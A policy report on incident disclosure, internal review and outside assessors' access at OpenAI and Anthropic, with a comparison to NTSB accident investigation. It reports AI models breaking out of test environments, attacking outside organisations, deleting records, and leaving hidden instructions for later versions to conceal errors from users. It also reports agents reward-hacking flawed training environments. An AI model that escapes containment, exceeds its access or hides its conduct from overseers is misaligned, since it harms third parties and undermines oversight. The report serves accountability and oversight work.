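OpenAI's rules were least developed for incidents that caused no obvious damage. The company confirmed that AI agents had filled a dormant wiki with posts. It said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and promised a disclosure framework within weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objected that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, which sets reporting deadlines of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for other serious harm. But the article acknowledged that the wiki incident fitted none of the code's categories, and that reports under the code go to the authorities rather than the public.

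OpenAI's disclosure process followed in September 2026 and covered six incidents. Its reported targets are six business days for a case that is ready to disclose and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. Such targets should prevent delays in disclosing finished cases, but they will do less to speed up a large inquiry. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack 36 days after announcing its part in it. A case also has no deadline until someone decides which category it belongs in.

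In the case of the Medicare portal, a website of the US government's health insurance programme, the access reportedly took place in June, OpenAI knew about it in August, and the company told the government on 10 September. Better monitoring might have shortened the delay of at least a month before OpenAI knew, but it would not have shortened the further delay of at least ten days before the company told the government.

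The dates do not show who was handling the case in the meantime. Investigators may have been checking their facts, lawyers may have been deciding whether the company had to report, or an executive may have put off the decision. OpenAI's published procedure would permit any of these. It commits the company to meeting legal deadlines but sets no time limit of its own for the steps that come first. A safety researcher who knew about the access in August would have found nothing in the framework about how long to wait or whom to approach next.

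### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic puts one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of its scaling policy. The officer approves decisions to develop and release models, interprets the policy, oversees its implementation and receives reports of violations. An employee who thought a release had broken the policy could therefore end up complaining to the person who approved the release. Anthropic has tried to prevent this by letting staff complain to at least one other person, an executive who does not report to the officer, and by also sending complaints about the officer to a board member. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, who approves the most important decisions jointly with the officer.

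Those decisions are based on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report assesses the catastrophic risks from the company's models and explains whether the benefits justify them. Anthropic intends the reports to go further than its system cards, which accompany each new model and mostly describe what it can do.

The policy sets out how the company produces a Risk Report:

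1. Experts inside the company assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other employees look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report and the feedback. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans.
4. They send the report, the internal feedback and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and which chooses some of its directors.

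The board and the Trust normally hear about a decision after the executives have made it, so they can object, but their approval is not required. But they also receive the internal feedback, which makes it hard for an executive to overrule a critic without the directors finding out. OpenAI has published no similar rule for the findings of its response teams.

Anthropic's executives need the approval of the board and the Trust for a report if a major part of the case for going ahead is that competitors' models already pose the same risks, so Anthropic's model adds little danger. The extra check is sensible here because a company under commercial pressure can nearly always point to a competitor that is about to do the same thing.

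Anthropic promises to share the final report without redactions with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. It expects these readers to speak up if the public version leaves out so much that outsiders could not judge the conclusions. For the most capable models, omissions on that scale make an external review compulsory. Outsiders have examined other reports too. For example, METR (2026) reviewed one section of the February 2026 edition. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, the Trust has had the power since April to request an external review and approve the reviewers.

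About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it has followed its main procedures. The policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from this check, so a poor decision would pass if Anthropic followed the procedures in making it.

### Review by a team that did not write the report

Anthropic piloted its most demanding internal check in 2025, when it asked its Alignment Stress-Testing Team to review a company report on the risk that one of its models might sabotage people's work. Anthropic published the report with the team's review and a review by METR. The staff who wrote the report largely agreed with both reviews but did not endorse every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting.

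Publishing the report before everyone agreed was a good decision. Waiting would have made it smoother, but readers would have learned less about its weak points. Publication also protects the reviewers a little, because a manager can't quietly tone down a criticism that is already public.

Anthropic has since let the Stress-Testing Team and other technical employees read the passages it removed from the public versions of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and its later report on Claude Mythos Preview. METR (2026) also read the unredacted Opus 4.6 report, received answers to more than two dozen questions and saw a draft of the team's review, which helps an outside reviewer know where to look.

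But the scaling policy doesn't entitle the team to any of this. In it, Anthropic promises to seek "comprehensive internal feedback" but doesn't name anyone who must give it. Anthropic could replace the team's review with comments from a few other employees and still comply. The executives who approve the report also run the company the team's members work for. That probably matters little when the members criticise a colleague's experiment, but it matters more if they think the chief executive should not have released a model.

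Even so, a report that executives must approve can contain bad news. Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August 2026 disclosed that the company's filters against help with biological and chemical weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access, and that many of the vendors who vetted them could not have screened out even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. It also reports that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no flagged conversation reached a reviewer.

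That disclosure suggests that executive approval does not always suppress embarrassing findings. The timing is less impressive, because the report came out about four months after the gap had closed. The company's rules allow that delay, since it publishes such reports every three to six months. The schedule also means that readers could not expect this edition, which covered the period up to 15 July, to include Anthropic's search for break-ins by Claude, which began eight days later.

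### How Anthropic examined its own incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives OpenAI's announcement of 21 July as the reason for that search, which nothing in the scaling policy had triggered. Staff began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day they had identified three incidents. On 27 July they notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the company that had built the tests, and on 30 July Anthropic published its account. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

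The work started late, though it then moved quickly. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, points out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents, and asks who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The criticism became harder to answer in August, when Anthropic found a fourth incident that dated from January.

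Anthropic accepts part of this. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it admits that when it expanded its monitoring of agents inside the company that spring, it missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Staff monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for the rest they generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The company has since deployed a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

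Anthropic has not named the staff who led the July review or the person who approved its conclusions. It worked with Irregular, which was also conducting its own investigation. Irregular knew the test environments well, so there was good reason to include it. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the tests connected to the internet, and each had reason to prefer some explanations to others. Anthropic wrote that, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", it would approach the fixes as though it alone were responsible. This was generous to Irregular, but it left the question about the logs publicly unanswered.

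The first account turned out to be too favourable in several ways. Anthropic has withdrawn its description of the incidents as closer to operational failures, but other corrections got less attention. In July the company found it somewhat encouraging that its newest model, an internal research model, stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. Anthropic later replayed that run from various points, and the model continued the attack in most replays. The company now thinks the good behaviour may have been luck. Its later assessment also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records during its attack, which the July account left out.

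All of these changes made the incidents look worse. Haste may explain this just as well as a wish to protect the company, but nobody independent checked the first interpretation before it was released. A second team, like the one that reviews the sabotage reports, might have asked how often the research model would stop if someone reran the test.

The August post also examined what had caused the behaviour. Anthropic suspected flaws in its training environments, the tasks on which a model practises during reinforcement learning. Some of these tasks reward cheating, and others cannot be completed without it. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that quality checks had found to be exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's released models did not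 misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations.

The experiment shows that such training can produce reckless behaviour, but not that it produced these incidents. Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the only cause. Outsiders could not have run the experiment without access to the environments and the means to train a large model. Someone else should still check the result, because researchers who train models have a professional interest in the answer.

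Anthropic already had a check on its training environments, but it had partly failed. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments and a person decided what to do about each one. In some cases these reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. By the spring of 2026 the company was also creating new environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and, during that time, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. It returned these to training only after repairs, and each repaired environment needed a new certification.

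Anthropic does not say whether those reviewers belonged to the teams that had built the environments, and the right remedy depends on this. If they were defending their own work, someone else needs to approve dismissals, whereas reviewers who were simply overwhelmed need more time or more colleagues. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and expects its monitoring staff to work more closely with the environments' owners. Closer cooperation should reduce honest mistakes, but it could also make it harder for a monitor to tell an owner that an environment must be removed.

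### Who answers to whom

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who check the details work for the executives whose decisions they may have to criticise. OpenAI's board committee, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust do not work for those executives, but their published powers mainly concern safety frameworks and Risk Reports. Anthropic must promptly tell its board about a proven breach of the scaling policy that involves a material safety risk, but this duty does not cover an incident in which a model breaks into another company without anyone breaching the policy. Neither company has published a rule that someone other than its executives must approve the findings of an incident review.

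| | OpenAI's incident procedure | Anthropic's review of July 2026 | Anthropic's Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Staff, after an alert or a report | Anthropic, after OpenAI's announcement | The company, every three to six months |
| Who does the work | Response teams; members not stated | Anthropic staff, not named, with Irregular | Experts inside the company |
| Who signs it off | Not stated | Not stated | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the Trust |
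| Who may read it | Not stated | The public, in a shortened account | At least 200 employees in full; the public with redactions |
| Do safety staff have a right to take part? | None stated, though OpenAI expects them to pause suspect activity | None stated | Anthropic must seek internal feedback, but no team has a right to give it |
| Do the reviewers work under the executives concerned? | Yes, except the board committee if it oversees the case | Yes, apart from Irregular | Yes, until the report reaches the board and the Trust |

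## On what terms may outside assessors talk to a developer's staff?

OpenAI and Anthropic can review their own incidents without an outsider's approval, so outsiders need an agreement with the company to question its staff. In the autumn of 2026, both companies signed agreements that bring outside assessors into their offices. These agreements set which employees an assessor may talk to, whether management is told about the conversation, and how much of it can be made public. Anthropic lets one assessor deal with its staff almost as a colleague would, while OpenAI controls assessors' contact with its staff much more closely.

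### What investigators ask for

METR set out its proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. A propensity is something a model tends to do. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators would interview staff. They would also need to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour in similar situations, and they would need complete transcripts or the environments in which the incident took place. They would search the training data with classifiers (here, models instructed to label each item), for instance to count how often similar incidents had occurred in training. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to study how it influenced the behaviour.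 A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also allowed for narrower ones that would give the public basic facts sooner.

Interviews require far fewer resources than the other items and make them more useful. A search of the training data works only if the investigator knows which data to search and what to look for, and employees often know both. Employees can also catch mistakes by the AI systems that read most of the transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk, one of the Hugging Face investigators, called their AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Interviews can also uncover facts that no file records, such as a spoken warning that a manager decided to ignore.

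On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In its October proposal for assessing alignment, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wrote that outside experimenters would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. That would include the training code and the company's simulation tools.

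The request for privacy adds substantially to METR's July request for interviews, because a company could grant the interviews and still send a lawyer or a manager to sit in on each one. An engineer who believes her manager ignored a warning is unlikely to say so in front of him.

### The September promises

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the first public promise of such access. In an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he pledged to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic and argued that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators similar access, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a few entities control the oversight.

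Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman's phrase "employee-like access". The phrase is vague, but employees can at least use many of the company's systems and ask colleagues questions without seeking permission. A company could give an assessor broad access to its systems but almost no freedom to question staff. For an incident review, that freedom may be more useful, because an outsider with a login still has to learn which of the company's many systems are relevant.

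On 18 September more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times reports three minimum conditions for this: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and its pay should not depend on its findings. These conditions concern the evaluator's organisation, so an assessor could meet all of them and still need permission to speak to an engineer.

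At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, committing to independent external auditors. The arrangement is voluntary, as Tom's Guide notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The Associated Press reported that the Accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. If the committee's members are independent of management, auditors could take complaints to people who don't run the company.

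OpenAI says the Accord commits it to "independent assessments of our safety controls" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Such assessments are much easier to provide than employee-like access, because an auditor can assess a control from documents and tests and meet only the people who present them. When OpenAI announced its assessors in November, it cited the Accord but not Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes the omission as a sign that the company is retreating from that stronger pledge, though he hopes he is wrong and that the pilots will be a step towards fulfilling it.

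### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November: METR; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive and other dangerous behaviour in advanced models; Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and, as quoted by ITPro, "discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work".

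Each assessor will study something different. Apollo will test four claims about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions: that training did not encourage it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI has reason to check, because it had already found GPT-5.6 Sol leaving instructions during training for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce will examine the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs on models after training, and Goodfire will analyse models while they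 train.

| | Apollo Research | METR (alignment assessment) | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months, with six people | First phase covers one training run | Six weeks from early December | Continuing collaboration |
| Access to staff | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo may suggest others | OpenAI's general promise of discussions with those responsible | No interviews in Transluce's published terms | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the work |
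| What OpenAI can keep out of print | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable; staff remarks that nobody has confirmed | Confidential information, under OpenAI's general rule | Intellectual property and other non-public information; every result on internal-only models | Confidential information, under OpenAI's general rule |

The scope of an agreement also limits what staff can usefully say. UA.News reports that OpenAI has confined Apollo's access to the agreed claims, specific models and set periods. An employee who knows about trouble with another model would be giving Apollo evidence on a question it hasn't been asked to answer. The Hugging Face investigators had this problem when researchers gave them the lead about training.

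METR has more freedom within its assignment. It may set its own priorities for the chosen training run and design its own searches and experiments, according to the OpenAI text in Mowshowitz. But OpenAI admits in a footnote, reported by Mother Jones, that the scope is narrower than what METR proposed for an alignment assessment.

Journalists have sometimes mixed up the agreements. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that Transluce can only approach researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a different restriction: OpenAI must approve the Transluce employees who will work on OpenAI's premises. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem really able to talk to employees.

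### When an employee approaches Apollo

Apollo has published the most detailed rules on contact with staff. OpenAI selects the employees with whom Apollo may talk. Suppose that an engineer who is not on the list has noticed something worrying and stops one of Apollo's assessors in a corridor. Boise State Public Radio's report and Apollo's own summary, which Mowshowitz reproduces, imply the following sequence:

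1. The assessor must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with the engineer.
2. Apollo can ask to speak to her, and OpenAI decides whether to authorise it.
3. If OpenAI agrees, the two talk. Apollo can use what it hears to decide which records to request or which experiments to run, but cannot yet publish it.
4. Apollo looks for other evidence. If it can establish the fact independently, it may publish the finding, subject to OpenAI's redactions.
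5. If it can't, it may ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that confirms the fact.
6. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. It may not publish what the engineer told it.

The most serious weakness is that OpenAI must authorise the conversation first. It can hardly do that without learning who wants to talk, so an engineer with a complaint about her manager would have to identify herself to the company before telling the assessor anything. That rules out the private interview METR asked for, at least for anyone not already on the list.

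Employees on Apollo's list are safer because OpenAI has approved the contact, but approval may not protect them fully. Tomek Korbak's job was to talk to METR, and by his account OpenAI still dismissed him over how he did it. An employee on the list would therefore want to know which subjects the permission covers and whether it includes follow-up questions by text message.

OpenAI has some reasons for caution. It had just spent weeks looking for the source of a leak, and an assessor who accepts confidential information from anyone could become a route for more leaks. An employee who approaches an assessor may also know only part of what happened. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to talk to people who are not on the list.

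Even so, a company acting in good faith will find it hard to choose good witnesses to its own mistakes. The natural choices are the team leaders who know the project best, and they are often the people who made the decisions under review. A junior engineer who objected to a decision may not occur to anyone. Apollo can propose her only if it has heard of her, and its assessors can't see OpenAI's internal Slack, where they might have found her objection. Von Arx says interviews with employees matter because "[t]hey tell you what you're missing", and interviews with people the company chose are the least likely to do that.

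### What an attestation can and cannot replace

The attestation rule makes little difference to technical facts that leave a record. If an engineer tells Apollo that a model tried to disable a monitor during training, Apollo can look for the episode in the transcripts and publish what it finds.

The rule matters much more when staff give evidence about past events that the assessor cannot check, as in the Hugging Face inquiry. The investigators' only source on the message boards that models had set up since May was OpenAI's researchers, and they published what the researchers told them. Under Apollo's terms, the investigators would have needed an attestation from OpenAI. The company might well have given one, because its own report also traced the behaviour to May, but the public would have learned of the researchers' evidence only if the company agreed.

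Evidence about decisions is even harder to confirm. Suppose an engineer says that she warned a manager before a test restarted and that the manager told her to carry on. If they spoke face to face, Apollo has no record to search. If OpenAI declines to confirm the conversation, readers will learn that it refused an attestation, but not whether the story was false, involved a trade secret or embarrassed someone senior. Apollo's summary forbids redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it doesn't forbid refusing to attest for that reason.

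OpenAI also has a legal reason to refuse. California has sued the company, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reports. A lawyer defending the company would probably advise against any avoidable formal admission, even a true one.

The rule does have merits. Memories are unreliable, and a company's formal confirmation is stronger evidence than a remark by someone the reader can't identify. An attestation also makes the company the public source of the claim, so Apollo need not reveal which employee spoke. These are good reasons to seek confirmation, but they don't justify leaving a claim out when the company won't confirm it. A newspaper could print the allegation as unconfirmed, alongside the company's denial, whereas Apollo can only tell its readers that something is missing.

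### Redactions, disputes and conflicts of interest

Transluce has published the clearest account of how disputes with OpenAI will work. A disagreement about access or redactions goes first to Transluce's point of contact at the company. Transluce can then take it to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee and, if that fails, raise its concerns with the committee directly. Direct access is a useful safeguard because the committee doesn't answer to the executives, but it is not outside arbitration.

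Transluce will have editorial control of its report, but OpenAI will see the text before publication and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also publish a record of the access it requested and what OpenAI granted or refused. Apollo's readers would find such a record useful too. Publishing refusals might also lead companies to refuse less often.

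Another restriction would be far more damaging in an incident inquiry. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of such a model. An assessor on Transluce's terms could have examined that model thoroughly but could not have published the results. The full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee, so OpenAI's directors would know about them, but nobody outside the company could judge whether the directors had acted on them.

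OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A developer must have some say over who handles its most sensitive models, but a broad reading of "conflict of interest" could keep out a former employee or a persistent critic who knows where to look. The published terms give Transluce no comparable control over the OpenAI employees who would answer its questions.

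Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. OpenAI's researchers are the primary audience for Goodfire's work and will use it to make safety improvements, so Mowshowitz likens the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence. Helping a developer debug its models is valuable but differs from checking the developer's claims, and OpenAI describes both as independent assessment.

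### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. According to CNA, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information.

Anthropic's terms differ most from OpenAI's in how freely staff may talk to assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team just as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An engineer who noticed a problem would not need to be on a list to raise it with METR. The encouragement also makes retaliation harder to defend, because a manager would have to explain punishing an employee for doing what the company had asked. Anthropic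 would protect staff better still by putting the encouragement in a written rule that also said what they may not share.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open, according to CNA. The final terms were therefore negotiated, and other assessors may be able to get similar ones.

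Excluding privileged material could hinder an incident review. Lawyers often become involved soon after a serious incident, and privilege can cover what employees tell them in confidence. METR might then be free to question an engineer about the incident but unable to read the account she gave the lawyers in the first week, when her memory was fresh.

METR has had three different relationships with Anthropic's staff. When it reviews Anthropic's risk assessments, it starts from a document the company has written. It reviewed the pilot sabotage report in October 2025, the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and, in May, the automated research section of the February Risk Report. It then published reviews of two sections of the August edition, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings on 20 October and the other on automated research on 5 November. Staff can answer questions during such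 a review, as they did for the Opus 4.6 report, but reviewers tend to ask about what the document covers. They could easily miss a problem that the company's writers never noticed.

In METR's inquiry into Claude's break-ins, employees are witnesses, and METR can ask them about anything missing from Anthropic's account. The embedded team has no incident to investigate. It works alongside employees and can learn how the company normally operates. This should make the next inquiry faster, because the investigators would already know whom to ask.

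### Anthropic's other evaluators

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. In the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier, which combines similar publication rights with employee-like access.

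SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous Risk Report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August edition. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. A trial period is a sensible precaution with such dangerous material, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying the company until Anthropic decides.

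The partnership with the consulting firm Accenture is larger and raises more doubts about independence. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will evaluate models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) said that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, speak directly to staff and follow the decisions about how the company builds and deploys models. They could also report incidents. By mid-October, however, Anthropic was describing all its partnerships except METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. The September description therefore seems to set out an aim rather than what Faculty's staff can do now.

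Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. According to Tom's Guide, they have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. The letter published on the same day as the Accenture announcement includes the condition that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, and the partnership appears to break it. Even honest staff at Faculty may hesitate to write something that could lose their parent company a major partner. Anthropic says that in the long term the money for such work should come from pooled or government sources.

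METR avoids this problem by taking no money from AI companies or their executives. It says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although developers including Anthropic and OpenAI give it free access and tokens. It can afford to refuse payment because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, according to a METR funding update. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Those ties matter more now that the same small organisation investigates Anthropic's incidents, reviews the company's reports and has a team in its offices. If METR published its evidence and its disagreements over redactions, readers could judge its independence by its work.

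### How far OpenAI is from its pledge

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo argued that genuinely independent scrutiny requires employee-level access, but accepted less and called the pilot an "ambitious first step", according to El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad para investigar la subversión de modelos*. Korbak, who had left OpenAI by then, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He has a personal grievance against the company, but the two assessors' descriptions support his view that the access falls short of the promise, though not his claim that OpenAI wants to back out of it.

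Von Arx tested the phrase by asking people to imagine being an employee who may discuss company information only with approved co-workers and who has no Slack. Access to Slack matters because messages show what people thought before anyone knew there would be an inquiry, while interviews depend on what they remember or are willing to say afterwards. In a review of why a team restarted a test, messages from the morning of the restart could be the best evidence.

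Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, and Transluce's access to raw chains of thought is indeed more than most outsiders have had. OpenAI's spokeswoman Gaby Raila told Boise State Public Radio that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Anthropic also said in September that there were no standards, but it had agreed to much freer terms with METR a month earlier. The lack of a standard is therefore a weak reason for pre-approved lists.

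Security is a better argument for restricting assessors' access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models earlier in the year and had later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer that lets outsiders see unreleased models and training code has to consider such risks. It can reduce them by vetting the assessors, giving them company laptops and controlling what they copy. These precautions address most of the risk to files and code. The case for also controlling which employees may speak is weaker, since an engineer can explain who approved a restart and who objected without revealing how to build the model.

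OpenAI may later loosen its terms. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 that would involve broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

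## How do older safety-critical industries use company insiders, and what has been proposed for AI?

AI developers decide by contract how far outside assessors may question their staff, but American airlines and aircraft makers have much less say after a crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, leads the investigation and decides which company employees may help and what they may do. It relies on that help because it is small. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, its roughly 400 employees deal with some 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, as well as about 500 accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines.

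### The party system

The Board calls an organisation that helps with an investigation a "party". Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a party must be connected to the accident through its employees, activities or products, and must be able to supply qualified technical staff. After an airliner crash, the Board usually names the airline, the makers of the aircraft and engines, and often the pilots' union. The Board must let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, take part in air accident investigations, but it can refuse anyone else. It can also expel a party that withholds information or ignores instructions.

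Where practicable, a party to the investigation may not send anyone who was directly involved in the accident. The engineer who approved a failed part would therefore be a witness, and a colleague who knows the design would join the investigation. This reduces the self-review threat and keeps the company's expertise, although the colleague still has a reason to protect the company.

The Board also bars people who hold legal positions or represent claimants or insurers from serving as party representatives. NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, the form that representatives sign, explains that they are there to assist a safety investigation, not to prepare for litigation. A company's lawyer has a duty to limit the company's liability, which can conflict with the investigators' need for all the facts. The Board generally excludes executives too, unless it needs their technical knowledge.

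Witnesses may still bring a lawyer to an interview. An older version of the rules, attached to the form, let the lawyer represent or advise the witness without further conditions. Under the current version, from 2017, the lawyer may not add to the witness's testimony or argue for the employer's interests. An engineer can therefore have legal help without the company using the interview to make its own case.

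A major investigation goes roughly as follows:

1. The investigator-in-charge, an NTSB employee, names the parties and sets up groups to document different aspects of the accident. Another NTSB employee chairs each group.
2. Company and union experts join the groups that need their knowledge. They help examine wreckage and records, and must immediately tell the chairman whatever they find.
3. Each group writes field notes, which every member signs. A member who disagrees with a passage writes the objection next to it.
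4. The chairman drafts a factual report, and the group's members comment on it. The chairman doesn't need their agreement.
5. The Board's staff analyse the facts without the parties. Each party may submit its own proposed findings, probable cause and safety recommendations, which go into the public record.
6. The Board's members decide the probable cause at a public meeting, during which the parties may not interact with them.

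Insiders can therefore be witnesses, technical investigators, contacts for outsiders and reviewers of a factual draft, but they can't decide what caused the accident. The Board doesn't assume that this limit makes them neutral, and it lets them argue for their company's preferred explanation as long as they do so in writing and under the company's name.

Each party also appoints a coordinator, who does much the same job as Tomek Korbak did for OpenAI in the METR inquiry. The Board requires the coordinator to be senior enough to answer its requests fully with little need for approval from above, but Korbak did not have that authority over what METR could see.

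The Board's confidentiality rules restrict what a party's representatives can tell their own company, while OpenAI's agreements mostly restrict what its staff can tell the assessor. The representatives may not withhold anything relevant from the Board. Within their company, they may share what they learn only with people who need it to fix a safety problem, and they need the investigator's permission to share it more widely.

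A company may run its own review alongside the Board's, but it must tell the investigator-in-charge what the review covers and hand over the findings. It must also identify any privileged passages, but the Board decides whether they are relevant and whether the investigation requires publishing them. METR and Redwood had no comparable right to OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face attack.

### What RAND found

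Boeing's conduct in the investigation of TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 that crashed in 1996, raised serious doubts about the party system. Boeing, which the Board had made a party, told investigators that it had no studies proving or disproving the theory that vapour had ignited in the centre fuel tank. It later emerged that the company had withheld a study of flammable vapour in the same tank on military versions of the 747.

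The Board's chairman, Jim Hall, asked RAND, a non-profit research organisation, to examine the system. Salon (1999) reported that many people considered the use of "potential defendants as key information suppliers" the system's glaring weakness. Defenders replied that every party had a conflict of interest and that the conflicts balanced one another. Critics thought the Board did too little to make companies disclose information that might implicate them.

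*Safety in the Skies*, a RAND report (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), found that the party process worked well under most circumstances, even though the parties' conflicts of interest could threaten the integrity of an investigation or appear to. It also found that too little training, poor equipment and facilities, and poor control of information threatened the Board's ability to lead the experts whom the parties supplied. The report recommended strengthening the party process rather than abolishing it.

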